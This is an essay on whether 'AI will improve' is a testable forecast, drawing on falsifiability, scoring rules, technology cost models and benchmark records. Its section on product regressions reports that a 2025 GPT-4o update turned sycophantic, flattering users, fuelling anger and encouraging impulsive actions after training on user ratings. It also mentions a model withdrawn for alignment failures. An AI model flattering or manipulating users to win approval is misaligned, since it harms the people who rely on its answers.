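# Is "AI will improve" a real forecast, and what must a prediction of AI progress specify?

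## What do people mean when they say AI will improve?

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually refers to computer systems that do work which otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. The current debate is mostly about large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. Most people encounter them as chatbots such as ChatGPT. One of the most common predictions about these systems is that they will improve. Company heads make this prediction, and so do many people who think the industry oversells its products. Critics reply that without a stated ability, measure, amount or date, the claim "AI will improve" cannot turn out wrong and is uninformative.

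People who say AI will improve expect very different futures. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said on 1 December 2026 that progress had accelerated in 2026 and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027. He thinks that what people expect of AI "will just have totally changed" by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). This forecast has a date but no way to measure the change, so two people could look at the same products in January 2028 and disagree about whether expectations had totally changed.

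Gary Marcus, one of the industry's best-known critics, also allows in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that AI may be getting better, but he doubts whether it will improve fast enough to justify the trillions that investors are putting in. Around the start of 2025, his *25 AI Predictions for 2025* described the previous year's models as still roughly at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, with "incremental changes". Others who expect modest gains use the sentence "AI will improve" almost word for word. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and a different Marcus, explains a wager between two people who both expect AI to develop gradually. This Marcus thinks a crash is unlikely partly because AI products "will continue to improve gradually".

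A few people deny that AI will improve. Richard Carrier, a historian, wrote in a blog post that science has proved many times over that chatbots "will never ever ever ever get better". He means chatbots that people use for general research and reasoning, and he thinks their error rate is as low as it will get. He grants that AI has a lasting use in narrow specialised tasks. He bases his claim on studies, but these measure the errors of existing chatbots, and a proof about all future ones would need an argument from the method itself. Carrier sketches such an argument, that the programs guess from statistical associations between words and understand none of them, but he doesn't derive a minimum error rate from it.

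Carrier's post also describes asking Google about "vulgar" manuscripts of Homer, a technical term for the popular text as opposed to the curated one. Google's chatbot answered that Jerome had written them in Latin. A year later, the same query returned a correct answer with relevant sources. One query can't establish an error rate, and Carrier reasonably asks how a user could know when the system has learned and when it hasn't. Still, most people would call that an improvement, and it is consistent with his denial only because he means something more exact than "get better".

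### Where the objection comes from

The claim "AI will improve" comes true if Altman is right and AI transforms science within a year or so, but also if the cautious bettor is right and the products get a little better each year. It would even come true if progress stopped tomorrow for thirty years and then some laboratory added a single point to a single test score. A listener cannot tell which of these futures the speaker expects. The speaker can take credit for every advance and never has to admit a disappointment, because the claim has no deadline. This objection is serious, and it doesn't depend on any view about how good AI is.

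No More Marking, which makes software for marking schoolwork, points out in a blog post that "AI will improve" doesn't include a date. Humanity may eventually solve fusion power, but it makes a huge difference whether that takes six months, six years or sixty.

The more general complaint predates the present argument about AI. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Philip Tetlock (2015), a psychologist who co-led a multi-year forecasting study called the Good Judgment Project, said that high-status pundits have learned to appear to take risks without taking them. They describe a vivid scenario, very good or very bad, and attach vague qualifiers to it. Because they give no conditions, time frame or likelihood, nobody can assess their accuracy. Tetlock granted that this is partly rational, since the world is full of surprises and vagueness helps pundits keep the trust of a community of fellow believers.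 His remedy was the forecasting tournament, whose entrants must give explicit probabilities for well-defined outcomes within well-defined periods, so that their forecasts can be scored. The complaint fits Altman's remark better than it fits the bare claim that AI will improve, which is vague but not dramatic.

Fredrik deBoer, a writer who doubts that AI will upend the economy, made a similar charge against AI enthusiasts in February 2026. He said in an interview that they make extravagant claims and then retreat to longer periods when pressed, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). DeBoer thought the blogger Scott Alexander had done this by answering his offer of a three-year wager with a ten-year one. In a written version quoted in the economist Arnold Kling's *AI and the Economy*, deBoer says that fuzzy terms such as AGI (artificial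 general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people do) "let people move the goalposts endlessly".

The complaint may be fair in general, but Alexander is a poor example of it. In *My AI Opinions*, published in June, Alexander (2026) defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If he held roughly that view in February, a ten-year bet suited it much better than a three-year one, and he had nothing to retreat from.

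### What a forecast contains

Alexander's statement is a forecast, meaning a statement about a future event or quantity, with a date and a probability. The probability is how likely the speaker thinks the event is, from 0 to 100%. If the speaker doesn't state it outright, a listener has to infer it from what the speaker is willing to stake.

A bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a long-time funder of research on the risks of AI, shows how much work it takes to turn a vague claim into a forecast. Karnofsky started from the claim that "Stuff is going to get extremely crazy (due to AI)". Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year up to the end of 2044, real gross world product (the world economy's total output, adjusted for inflation) is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half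 of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky risks $1,000 to gain $5,000, which implies a probability of one in six, or about 17%. Leaving aside interest and any other motive for betting, he should accept if he thinks his chance of winning is higher than that.

The written terms are the bet's resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a forecast came true, including who decides and from what source. Caplan, one of the two parties, is the judge. He decides whether it is "plausible" that output crossed either line "conceptually", and not just in the official figures. That leaves him a lot of discretion, and the bet works only because Karnofsky trusts him. Unlike "extremely crazy", the terms do fix the size of the change and the last year in which it can happen.

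Karnofsky also believes that his side of the bet would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period of human history. The baseline, the simple prediction that a forecaster must beat to show skill, is therefore that the next twenty years will be like the others. For the abilities of AI systems, the natural baseline is usually that the recent trend continues. After several years of fast progress, that baseline already includes large gains.

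A forecaster has to commit to all this beforehand. Taylor Gordon Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, describes looking forward to gloating at Christmas 2027 over a rival scenario's failure, then realising that this would not count without a public prediction to point to. A prediction with a date also needs an outcome that someone can test. In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define "powerful AI" in testable terms before arguing against this forecast.

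### What the sentence can mean

Both "AI" and "improve" leave room for interpretation. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, calls "AI" a "terrible word" and uses it as a stand-in for machine learning, or for computers that try to solve tasks humans can, or for whatever definition the reader likes. "Improve" raises the further questions of what the systems get better at and who is measuring. The main readings are these:

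- Some system gets better on some measure. A new chatbot scores one point more than the last on one benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that people use to compare AI systems.
- The frontier, meaning the best system available at a given date, gets better on a named measure. The research organisation METR estimates how long a software task, timed by how long skilled humans take over it, the best systems can complete half the time. According to the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, that length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024.
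- The product that most people use gets better. Carrier's second Google query is a small instance, and Ethan Mollick's rule that today's AI is the worst you will ever use is a prediction of this kind.
- AI gets better at every important task. Next year's systems would have to beat this year's at proofs, legal advice, fiction and everything else that matters.
- AI of equal quality gets cheaper or faster. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, reports that OpenAI pitched its GPT-6.1 Sol model as approaching the quality of its flagship, Astra, at a much lower price.
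- AI gets better at tasks it can already do. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman within a few years at engineering large computing systems, without becoming "dramatically different in nature".
- AI becomes able to do new things. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes, marvels that models which could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 had by 2026 solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical problems that carry a million-dollar prize.

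One of these meanings can come true while another fails. In *AI #196*, from late November 2026, Zvi reported that a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In the same issue he judged that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing. By then, the prediction that some system would improve on some measure had come true many times, but much remained to be shown for the prediction that AI would improve at every important task. Price can also improve more than quality does. In its post, No More Marking predicts large cuts in the cost of language models but is much less hopeful about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make up. Even Sol, which costs less than Astra, only approached Astra's quality.

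A laboratory may also have a stronger model than any the public can use. OpenAI withdrew what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning that it did not behave as its makers intended, and offered customers the cheaper Sol. A claim about the frontier therefore has to specify who the models are available to.

A forecast can name a measure and still be hard to check. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* reported a finding by METR, an outside group, that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. As Noahpinion points out, METR used Anthropic's internal capability index and data that are not public. Outsiders who want to check the result have to guess at much of it.

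Michael Dickens thinks that people too readily adopt one of the narrower readings. In Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (August 2026), he writes that people commonly assume AI will keep getting better at coding and at helping with research but will not learn strategic planning or physical work. He points out that AI could not write working code until 2021, and then only in short snippets that needed a human to catch the errors. It has written code on its own only since 2025. In 2021 it could not reliably do arithmetic, and by August 2026 it was settling century-old conjectures every week, though Dickens notes that nearly all of these results were counterexamples rather than positive proofs. He argues that predicting AI will improve without gaining new skills is a strong prediction that recent history doesn't support. He is wary of projects that give AI the part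 it does well today and reserve the rest for people, since AI may do both parts well by the time the project finishes. He does not claim to know which skills AI will gain next, or in what order.

The history is good evidence that today's list of skills isn't final, but weaker evidence about any particular missing skill. Whether a skill counts as new also depends partly on how one describes it. Going from four-digit sums to a Millennium Prize problem is a new ability if the skill is "original research", but a very large gain in an old one if the skill is "mathematics". Lambert and Dickens could therefore disagree about whether the same model was different in nature from earlier ones.

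These readings all concern what AI systems are like, but many people who argue about improvement care more about how the systems affect the world. Capability is what a system can do under stated test conditions, and deployment is its use in ordinary work and life. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI will get much better very fast, which he thinks has clearly proved correct, from the prediction that it will transform the world. On the second, he asks where the growth and the job losses are. In a later piece, *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, he says that people on his side prefer to look at market indicators, and he quotes a critic who points instead to measures of capability. The two sides can easily end up arguing about different things. Alexander's forecast is about what AI is intelligent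 enough to do, but a reader in the comments at Astral Codex Ten proposed a bet on whether employment in knowledge-based fields would fall 5% by the end of 2027. If firms were slow to use the AI they had, Alexander could be right about ability and still lose that bet.

### Four charges in one word

Critics who call the bare claim "AI will improve" vacuous may mean any of four things. The four cannot all be true, because a meaningless sentence cannot also be almost certainly true.

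According to one objection, "AI will improve" is meaningless until someone defines "AI" and "improve." To test this objection, we can ask whether people could agree on what would make each reading above true, and whether listeners can usually tell from context which reading a speaker means.

The claim that AI will improve is falsifiable if people could make, and describe in advance, an observation that would rule it out. That may well depend on whether the claim means "some system will improve on some measure some day" or "the most capable systems will improve on this benchmark by next December".

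Another complaint is that "AI will improve" is a platitude because it is almost certainly true. This complaint is about how probable the claim is, which has little to do with whether evidence could refute it. "The sun will rise tomorrow" is nearly certain, but a single morning without a sunrise would refute it. Testing the complaint requires estimating how likely the claim was before the evidence came in, for a given reading and period. Carrier's denial is relevant because informed people shouldn't dispute a platitude, so it matters how good his reasons are.

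The last objection is that the claim is useless to the listener. That depends on who is listening and whether hearing the claim would change a decision they have to make. The speaker from No More Marking once asked an audience at Eton College whether a 17-year-old in England should learn to drive. Someone convinced that self-driving cars are inevitable in the very near future should say no, but most of the audience said yes. They could have said yes while fully believing that self-driving cars would improve, because the decision depended on how soon. Williams argues that direction can matter a great deal even without a speed. He thinks the best sceptical arguments are about how fast and how far AI will go, not about its direction, and that this agreement on direction has "huge importance".

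## Could the claim turn out to be false?

Critics who think that "AI will improve" can never be wrong usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. The speaker gives no date by which AI will have improved.
2. The speaker names no measure, so a gain on any measure will do.
3. No finite number of observations can refute a prediction that something will happen at some time or other.
4. Therefore, nothing that anyone observes could count against the prediction that AI will improve.

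The principle about undated predictions comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper (1959) discussed "strictly existential" statements such as "there are white ravens", which claim that something exists without specifying where or when. One white raven would prove the statement, but no number of black ravens can refute it, because a white one may live where nobody has looked or may not have hatched yet. Laws of nature, by contrast, can be refuted but not proved. Popper rewrites the conservation of energy as "There is no perpetual motion machine", which a single working machine would refute but centuries of failed attempts to build one can't prove.

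"AI will improve" differs slightly from Popper's examples. He called statements "strict" only if they refer to no particular place, time or object, and people who say AI will improve are implicitly referring to Earth and to today's AI. Someone could in principle examine every AI system on Earth, but nobody could ever finish checking future ones, so the argument still holds against anyone who means "some day".

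The argument above supports the charge that "AI will improve" is irrefutable, but not the charge some critics want to make, that it is meaningless. Popper used falsifiability to separate empirical science from metaphysics. He thought metaphysical ideas had been very important to the study of the universe, so he can't have considered them nonsense. Under a rival test, a statement is meaningful only if someone could in principle verify it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he rejected this test partly because it would make "unicorns exist" a scientific statement. "AI will improve" passes the rival test easily, since one better model would verify it.

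Carrier's claim that general-purpose chatbots will never get better, like a natural law, allows no exceptions, so a single chatbot with a clearly lower error rate would refute it. This doesn't make Carrier right, but he risks being proved wrong in a way that someone who says "AI will improve some day" does not.

Popper also allowed for existential claims that belong to a larger theory. Chemists searched in vain for element 72, hafnium, until the physicist Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties from his theory. Popper added in a footnote that an existential claim can make the theory around it more testable. Similarly, many people expect AI to improve because developers keep training models with more computing power. If a developer trained a much larger model and it did no better than the last one, these people would have less reason to expect improvement, even if they had never set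 a deadline. A prediction based only on a feeling that technology gets better can't be tested in a comparable way.

The premise most open to dispute is that the speaker gives no date. The words contain none, but people usually say them in a context that can supply one. If a head teacher is writing next year's homework rules and a colleague remarks that AI will improve, both understand the colleague to mean within a year or so. That prediction can fail. But unless the two wrote the date down, the colleague can later deny having meant it, which is roughly what deBoer accuses AI enthusiasts of doing.

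### From the weakest reading to the strongest

The weakest reading is that some AI system will get better on some measure. With a deadline of the end of 2027, for example, this would be false if no AI system did better at anything than the systems of 2026 did. That would take something close to a worldwide halt, and even then the speaker could look for a new measure on which some system had gained. A deadline therefore makes this reading refutable in principle, but to check it, a critic also needs the speaker to list the measures beforehand.

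Many forecasters talk instead about the frontier on a named measure. This can mean the best model so far or the best model that people can use on a given day, and the two are easy to confuse. The best score so far can never go down, because a new model's score replaces the record only if it is higher. Mathematicians call this a running maximum. In the same way, Mike Powell's 1991 long-jump record stood for more than thirty years, and shorter jumps by other athletes could not lower it.

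A record can't fall, so a prediction that it will rise is wrong only if no model beats it by the deadline. Releasing weaker models doesn't count against the prediction. The performance of the best model available to people can fall, however, because a company can withdraw that model or a government can ban it.

A prediction that a better model will appear by a given date can turn out false, because the top score sometimes goes unbeaten for months. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model. OpenAI released GPT-4, which scores 125.8 on the index, on 14 March 2023. No model beat that score until 29 February 2024, 352 days later, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached 126.9. If someone had predicted on the day of GPT-4's release that a model would beat it on this index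 within eleven months, they would have been wrong by 15 days. With a deadline of one year, the prediction would have been correct with two weeks to spare.

Since then the lead has changed much more often. By Epoch's count, 17 models led between Claude 3 Opus and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days, followed by o1-mini at 96. Someone who predicted a better model within three months each time a new model took the lead would have been wrong only twice by June 2026. The same prediction made in 2023 would have been off by most of a year.

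These dates are less exact than they look. Epoch worked them out in retrospect, and a forecaster in March 2023 could not have looked up today's version of the index. Old scores also shift slightly when Epoch refits it. Most importantly, Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 1.1 points, which is less than the uncertainty in Epoch's score for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. That score is 129.25, with a range from 127.03 to 133.27. If a forecaster and a critic had agreed in 2023 to count only a clear win, GPT-4's lead would probably have lasted longer than 352 days. Epoch says such a rule would moderately lengthen several of the later leads.

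Scores are also noisy, so a developer who tests enough models will eventually get a record by chance. If the 168 models in the index were all equally good and differed only by noise, testing them one after another would produce fewer than six record-holders on average, including the first. Epoch finds 18, counting GPT-4. The size of the gains is even better evidence against luck. GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June 2026, scores 161.29, and the bottom of its uncertainty range is more than 30 points above GPT-4's score. So chance could explain some changes of leader but not the overall rise.

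The readings about price and skills can also turn out to be false, once they have a date. For example, the prediction that AI of equal quality will get cheaper by the end of 2027 is false if nobody has by then sold a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for less than Sol costs today. The lowest price so far, too, can only fall or stay the same, but the lowest price currently on offer can rise.

The prediction that AI will get better at tasks it can already do fails if scores on those tasks level off. On a test with a maximum score, this can happen even if AI is still improving, because no later model can beat one that gets every question right.

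A forecaster who predicts that AI will gain new abilities needs to list things that no AI can do on the day of the prediction. If no AI can do any of them by the deadline, the prediction was wrong. Without the list, a determined optimist can nearly always find something new to count as a success.

### Products can get worse

The companies that run ChatGPT and Claude decide which model users get, and they withdraw old versions and adjust current ones. Any of these decisions can make the product worse, so users don't automatically get the best model so far.

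OpenAI did this to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, in April 2025. An update that finished rolling out on 25 April made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added, among other changes, a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April, and the process took about a day.

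Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to trust the users. It withdrew the update within days and later said that this decision had been wrong. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that the next update would do better in user trials and still have been wrong to predict that ChatGPT would be better on 26 April than on 23 April.

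Later that year, Claude's answers got worse for a different reason. Three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered their quality from August to early September, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). According to the summary of that report in The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic's systems sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code in some answers, and picked lower-quality responses more often than they should have. These were faults in how Anthropic ran Claude, so a test of the same model on properly working servers might have shown no change.

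The version of a product also matters. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made responses worse for some users of its programming tool Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect developers using Claude through the company's API, which lets other programs use the model. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April. Until then, a Claude Code user and an API developer could have disagreed about whether Claude had got worse and both been right.

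OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a slightly different case. Customers never had the model, so what they could use stayed the same. A prediction that OpenAI would release a better flagship that autumn would have been wrong, however capable the unreleased model was.

Most of these declines were short. OpenAI reversed its update within a week, and Anthropic fixed its bugs. Short declines refute the prediction that a product will never be worse than it was the day before, but not the prediction that it will be better in a year. Anyone predicting that products will improve should therefore say which two dates to compare, and preferably use an average over several weeks, so that one bad update doesn't determine the result.

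The reading that AI will get better at every important task is the easiest to refute, because one exception is enough. A good candidate comes from o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025 as the successor to o1. In the model's system card, a report on its safety tests, OpenAI (2025) described o3 as excellent at difficult mathematics, programming and science. But on PersonQA, a set of questions about people with publicly available answers, o3 hallucinated at a rate of 33%, against 16% for o1, although its accuracy also rose, from 47% to 59%. On SimpleQA, a broader set of about four thousand factual questions, the hallucination rate rose from 44% to 51% while accuracy barely changed.

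OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more true ones and more false ones, though it said the cause needed more research. But o3 also seems to have been less reliable when it did answer. If both percentages are shares of all the PersonQA questions, o1 attempted about 63% of them and got a quarter of those wrong, while o3 attempted 92% and got more than a third of those wrong.

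Whether o3 improved on o1 at answering questions about people depends on how much a wrong answer matters. If a model gets one point for a right answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty for a wrong one, o3 scores higher than o1 until the penalty exceeds about 0.7 points, after which o1 scores higher. A quiz player might well prefer o3, while a journalist checking an obituary should probably have stayed with o1. Two people who agree on every number can still disagree about whether the model improved, unless they agree on the penalty first.

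### How often other technologies fail to improve

A prediction of improvement can be refutable and still have little chance of being wrong. Other technologies offer some evidence about how large that chance is. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) examined how well a simple extrapolation would have predicted the costs of products such as transistors, plastics and solar panels.

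Their starting point is a model that statisticians call a random walk with drift. It uses the logarithm of the cost, because equal steps on a logarithmic scale correspond to equal percentage changes. Each year, the cost changes according to this rule:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shock is a random number from a bell-shaped distribution with an average of zero, and the volatility is the typical size of the shocks (their standard deviation). Shocks accumulate, so if a shortage of raw material makes solar panels unusually expensive one year, the forecast for every later year starts from that higher price. In the more traditional approach, the analyst draws a straight line through the data and expects the cost to return to the line after a bad year. Farmer and Lafond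 found that the random walk forecasts better on average, especially over short periods.

For solar modules, for example, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly price changes to estimate a drift of -0.10, which is a fall of roughly 10% a year, and a volatility of 0.15. With these values, the yearly price change should be between a 22% fall and a 5% rise in about two years out of three. Price increases are therefore normal even though the technology is improving quickly.

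Over one year, the expected fall in the logarithm of the price is 0.10 and the typical shock is 0.15. The price fails to fall if there is an upward shock of at least 0.10, or two-thirds of a standard deviation, which has about a 25% chance of happening. The expected fall grows in proportion to time, reaching 0.50 over five years. Independent shocks partly cancel out, so their combined size grows only with the square root of time, to about 0.34. The chance that the price is no lower than at the start therefore drops to about 7% over five years and about 2% over ten.

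Those percentages are too optimistic, however. They treat the drift as known, when it is an estimate from a limited number of years, and an error in it grows with every year of the forecast. They also treat the shocks as independent of one another. In the real data, one disappointing year tends to come after another. Farmer and Lafond therefore used a version of the model in which each yearly change includes 0.63 times the previous year's shock. Their formula for solar modules then gives a considerably higher chance of failure over long periods:

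| Years ahead | Chance that the price is no lower, simple random walk | The same chance with persistent shocks and an uncertain drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 26% |
| 5 | 7% | 14% |
| 10 | 2% | 8% |
| 17 | 0.3% | 5% |

Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%. Under the simple random walk, the chance is only about 0.3%. Anyone relying on the simple version would be far too confident that the price will fall, although a fall is very likely under both.

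Farmer and Lafond had good reason to prefer the more cautious version, because they tested both on past data. For each of 53 technologies, they made forecasts from every possible starting year, using only the previous six years of data, and compared them with what happened. This produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The simple random walk predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones, and their tests rejected it very strongly. The version with persistent shocks matched the real errors well. They found some evidence that progress more than 11 years ahead was slightly slower than forecast, but few of the technologies had records long enough to test this.

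The choice of technologies probably makes these results look better than they should. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement. These included petrol, American maize and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They chose which to drop using each technology's whole record, including years after the forecasts' starting points. They could therefore have dropped a product that got cheaper for ten years because it later lost all its gains. As a result, the results measure how often improvement pauses in technologies that improved overall. Someone who doesn't yet know whether a technology belongs in that group should expect more failures.

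Fast progress can also be unsteady. Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies that improved fastest on average had the largest shocks. The cost of DNA sequencing had a drift of -0.84, so it more than halved in an average year, but its volatility was 0.83. On the simple model, the cost therefore has about a 16% chance of not falling in a given year. That is lower than the 25% for solar modules, but sequencing was getting cheaper more than eight times as fast on the logarithmic scale.

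Under Wright's law, costs fall as total production of a product grows, while the generalised Moore's law that Farmer and Lafond tested extrapolates costs over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two, and Wright's law predicts only slightly better. The two laws also tend to be wrong at the same time and in the same direction.

Suppose someone predicts only that solar modules will be cheaper than today in at least one of the next five yearly figures. On the simple model, the chance of failure drops from 7% to about 2.5%, because a price that fell in the second year and then went back up would still count as a success. People who predict a new AI record are making this easier kind of prediction.

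It is less clear how far the actual percentages carry over to AI, because the quality of an hour of a chatbot's work changed between 2023 and 2026, whereas a watt of solar capacity was the same in 1980 and 2013. Farmer and Lafond had the same trouble with television sets, which improved greatly in quality while the data recorded only their cost. The closest AI equivalent to the cost of a watt would be the price of a fixed level of performance. The solar figures are at best an analogy for gains in ability. The general pattern is more useful. A prediction of improvement within a year has a substantial chance of failing even for a technology that is doing well, and that chance shrinks with a longer deadline.

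AI has gone through long periods of disappointment, called AI winters. After the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field in a 1973 report, the British government severely cut its support for AI research. In the late 1980s the market for specialised AI computers, known as Lisp machines, collapsed. Many confident predictions about what these systems would soon do for business were wrong. Yet performance kept rising on some measures. In 1988 the chess computer Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament, and in 1997 its successor Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess programs gained a lot from faster chips, so their progress doesn't prove that AI research as a whole was healthy. But an investor who bought shares in a Lisp machine maker in 1987, expecting AI to improve, could have been right about AI and still lost money.

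## How much does the claim tell a listener?

An investor who bought shares in a Lisp machine maker because he expected AI to improve would have gained almost nothing from a guarantee that it would. He believed it already. People learn more from a true statement the less likely they thought it was beforehand, and information theory measures this with surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(probability that the listener gave the statement beforehand)

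Information is measured in bits. Someone who sees a fair coin land heads learns one bit, and each further halving of the outcome's prior probability adds another.

The claim that the best available AI will be better at the end of next year than it is now tells some listeners more than others, depending on how likely they already thought it was. A listener who gave it a 98% chance learns 0.03 bits when it comes true, one who gave it 50% learns 1 bit, and one who gave it 20% learns 2.3 bits. Carrier, who denies that general-purpose chatbots will ever get better, would learn 6.6 bits if he gives improvement a 1% chance. Critics who call the claim uninformative are right about most people who follow AI, because those people already expect improvement.

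Popper had a version of this idea without the logarithm. He thought a theory has more content the more possible events it rules out. The philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap made this exact in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952). They imagined a simple language in which someone could list every possible state of the world, and they gave the states weights that added up to 1. The content of a statement is the total weight of the states it rules out. If the futures in which AI fails to improve have a weight of 2%, "AI will improve" has a content of 0.02. A self-contradiction has the maximum content because it rules out every state, but it can never be true, so content is useful to a listener only if the statement also has a decent chance of being right.

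A narrower forecast is that the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index will be between 180 and 184 on 1 September 2027. A listener who gives this a 20% chance learns 2.3 bits if it comes true, as much as a sceptic learns from the fact that AI improved. Any score in that range would be far above the June 2026 record of about 161, so the forecast includes the claim that the record will rise. If the listener was already 98% sure of a rise, 0.03 bits come from learning that the record rose and the other 2.29 from learning by how much.

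All these figures assume the listener learns that the claim is true. Someone who only hears a person make the claim learns less. Suppose a listener thinks improvement is 50% likely, and the speaker would predict it 90% of the time when it was coming and 60% of the time when it wasn't. After hearing the prediction, the listener should move only to 60%, a gain of about a quarter of a bit. If the speaker sells AI and would predict improvement whether or not it was coming, the listener should stay at 50%.

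### Easy predictions and skill

A forecaster can be right without skill. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued experimental tornado forecasts, and 96.6% of them were correct. Critics soon pointed out that he would have been right 98.2% of the time by always forecasting no tornado, because tornadoes are rare (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

Forecasters who state probabilities can use a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability against what happened. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the best-known one, now called the Brier score, in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

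Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who gave "AI will improve" a 98% chance scores 0.0004 if it does, one who gave it 97% scores 0.0009, and one who gave it 50% scores 0.25. The score therefore separates the 50% forecast from the other two but barely distinguishes between 97% and 98%. If AI fails to improve, the 98% forecaster scores 0.9604 and the 97% forecaster 0.9409, so the more confident one loses by 0.0195, when he could have won by only 0.0005. Even if 98% is exactly right, his expected advantage is only 0.0001 per question. That advantage would take about 3,000 independent questions of this kind to reach twice its standard error, and there will never be that many independent years of AI progress to forecast.

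Murphy did much to clarify how forecasters should measure skill, by comparing their scores with those of a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average Brier score ÷ baseline's average Brier score)

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who only matches the baseline, and negative for one who does worse. A single easy question can greatly overstate a forecaster's skill. If the baseline probability of improvement is 97%, the forecaster says 98% and AI improves, the skill is 0.56. If AI fails to improve in two out of a hundred such questions, the forecaster's average score is 0.0196 and the baseline's is 0.0197, so the skill falls to 0.005.

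The narrow forecast about Epoch's index can beat the baseline, or lose to it, by more than a broad forecast can. Suppose the baseline gives the range from 180 to 184 a 20% chance and the forecaster gives it 50%. If the index lands in that range, the forecaster's Brier score is better than the baseline's by 0.39. If it lands elsewhere, his score is worse by 0.21. One such question won't show whether he is skilled, but a few dozen might. The choice of baseline also matters, because almost any optimist looks skilled when compared with a baseline that assumes AI will stay as it is.

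The psychologist Paul Meehl made a related complaint about his own field in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967). Psychologists often derived nothing from a theory except that one group would score higher than another, then counted any statistically significant difference in that direction as support. Meehl objected that nearly everything in psychology correlates at least slightly with everything else. In his data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, 91% of the pairs among 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religion and a liking for woodwork, showed a statistically significant relationship. With a big enough sample, a worthless theory that predicts only a direction therefore has about an even chance of success. More precise measurements made the theories Meehl criticised easier to confirm, whereas they make theories in physics harder to confirm because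 physicists usually predict a number.

Meehl returned to the point in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978). Nobody would be impressed by a theory of climate that predicted rain at some time next April, but a theory that correctly predicted rain on exactly seven days that month might get some attention. "AI will improve" is much closer to the first prediction. It is an even weaker test than Meehl's coin toss, because the best score so far can't go down and new models come out every few weeks. People who think AI improves because of computing power, people who think it improves because of better training data, and people with no theory at all will all predict a new record next year.

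### Growth that continues, levels off or crawls

People who expect exponential growth, people who expect growth to level off and people who expect slow gains nearly all think that next year's best AI will be better than this year's. Suppose the three groups put the probability of this at 98%, 97% and 95%. An observer who thinks the three views are equally likely, and then sees AI improve, should change their probabilities for the views from 33.3% each to 33.8%, 33.4% and 32.8%.

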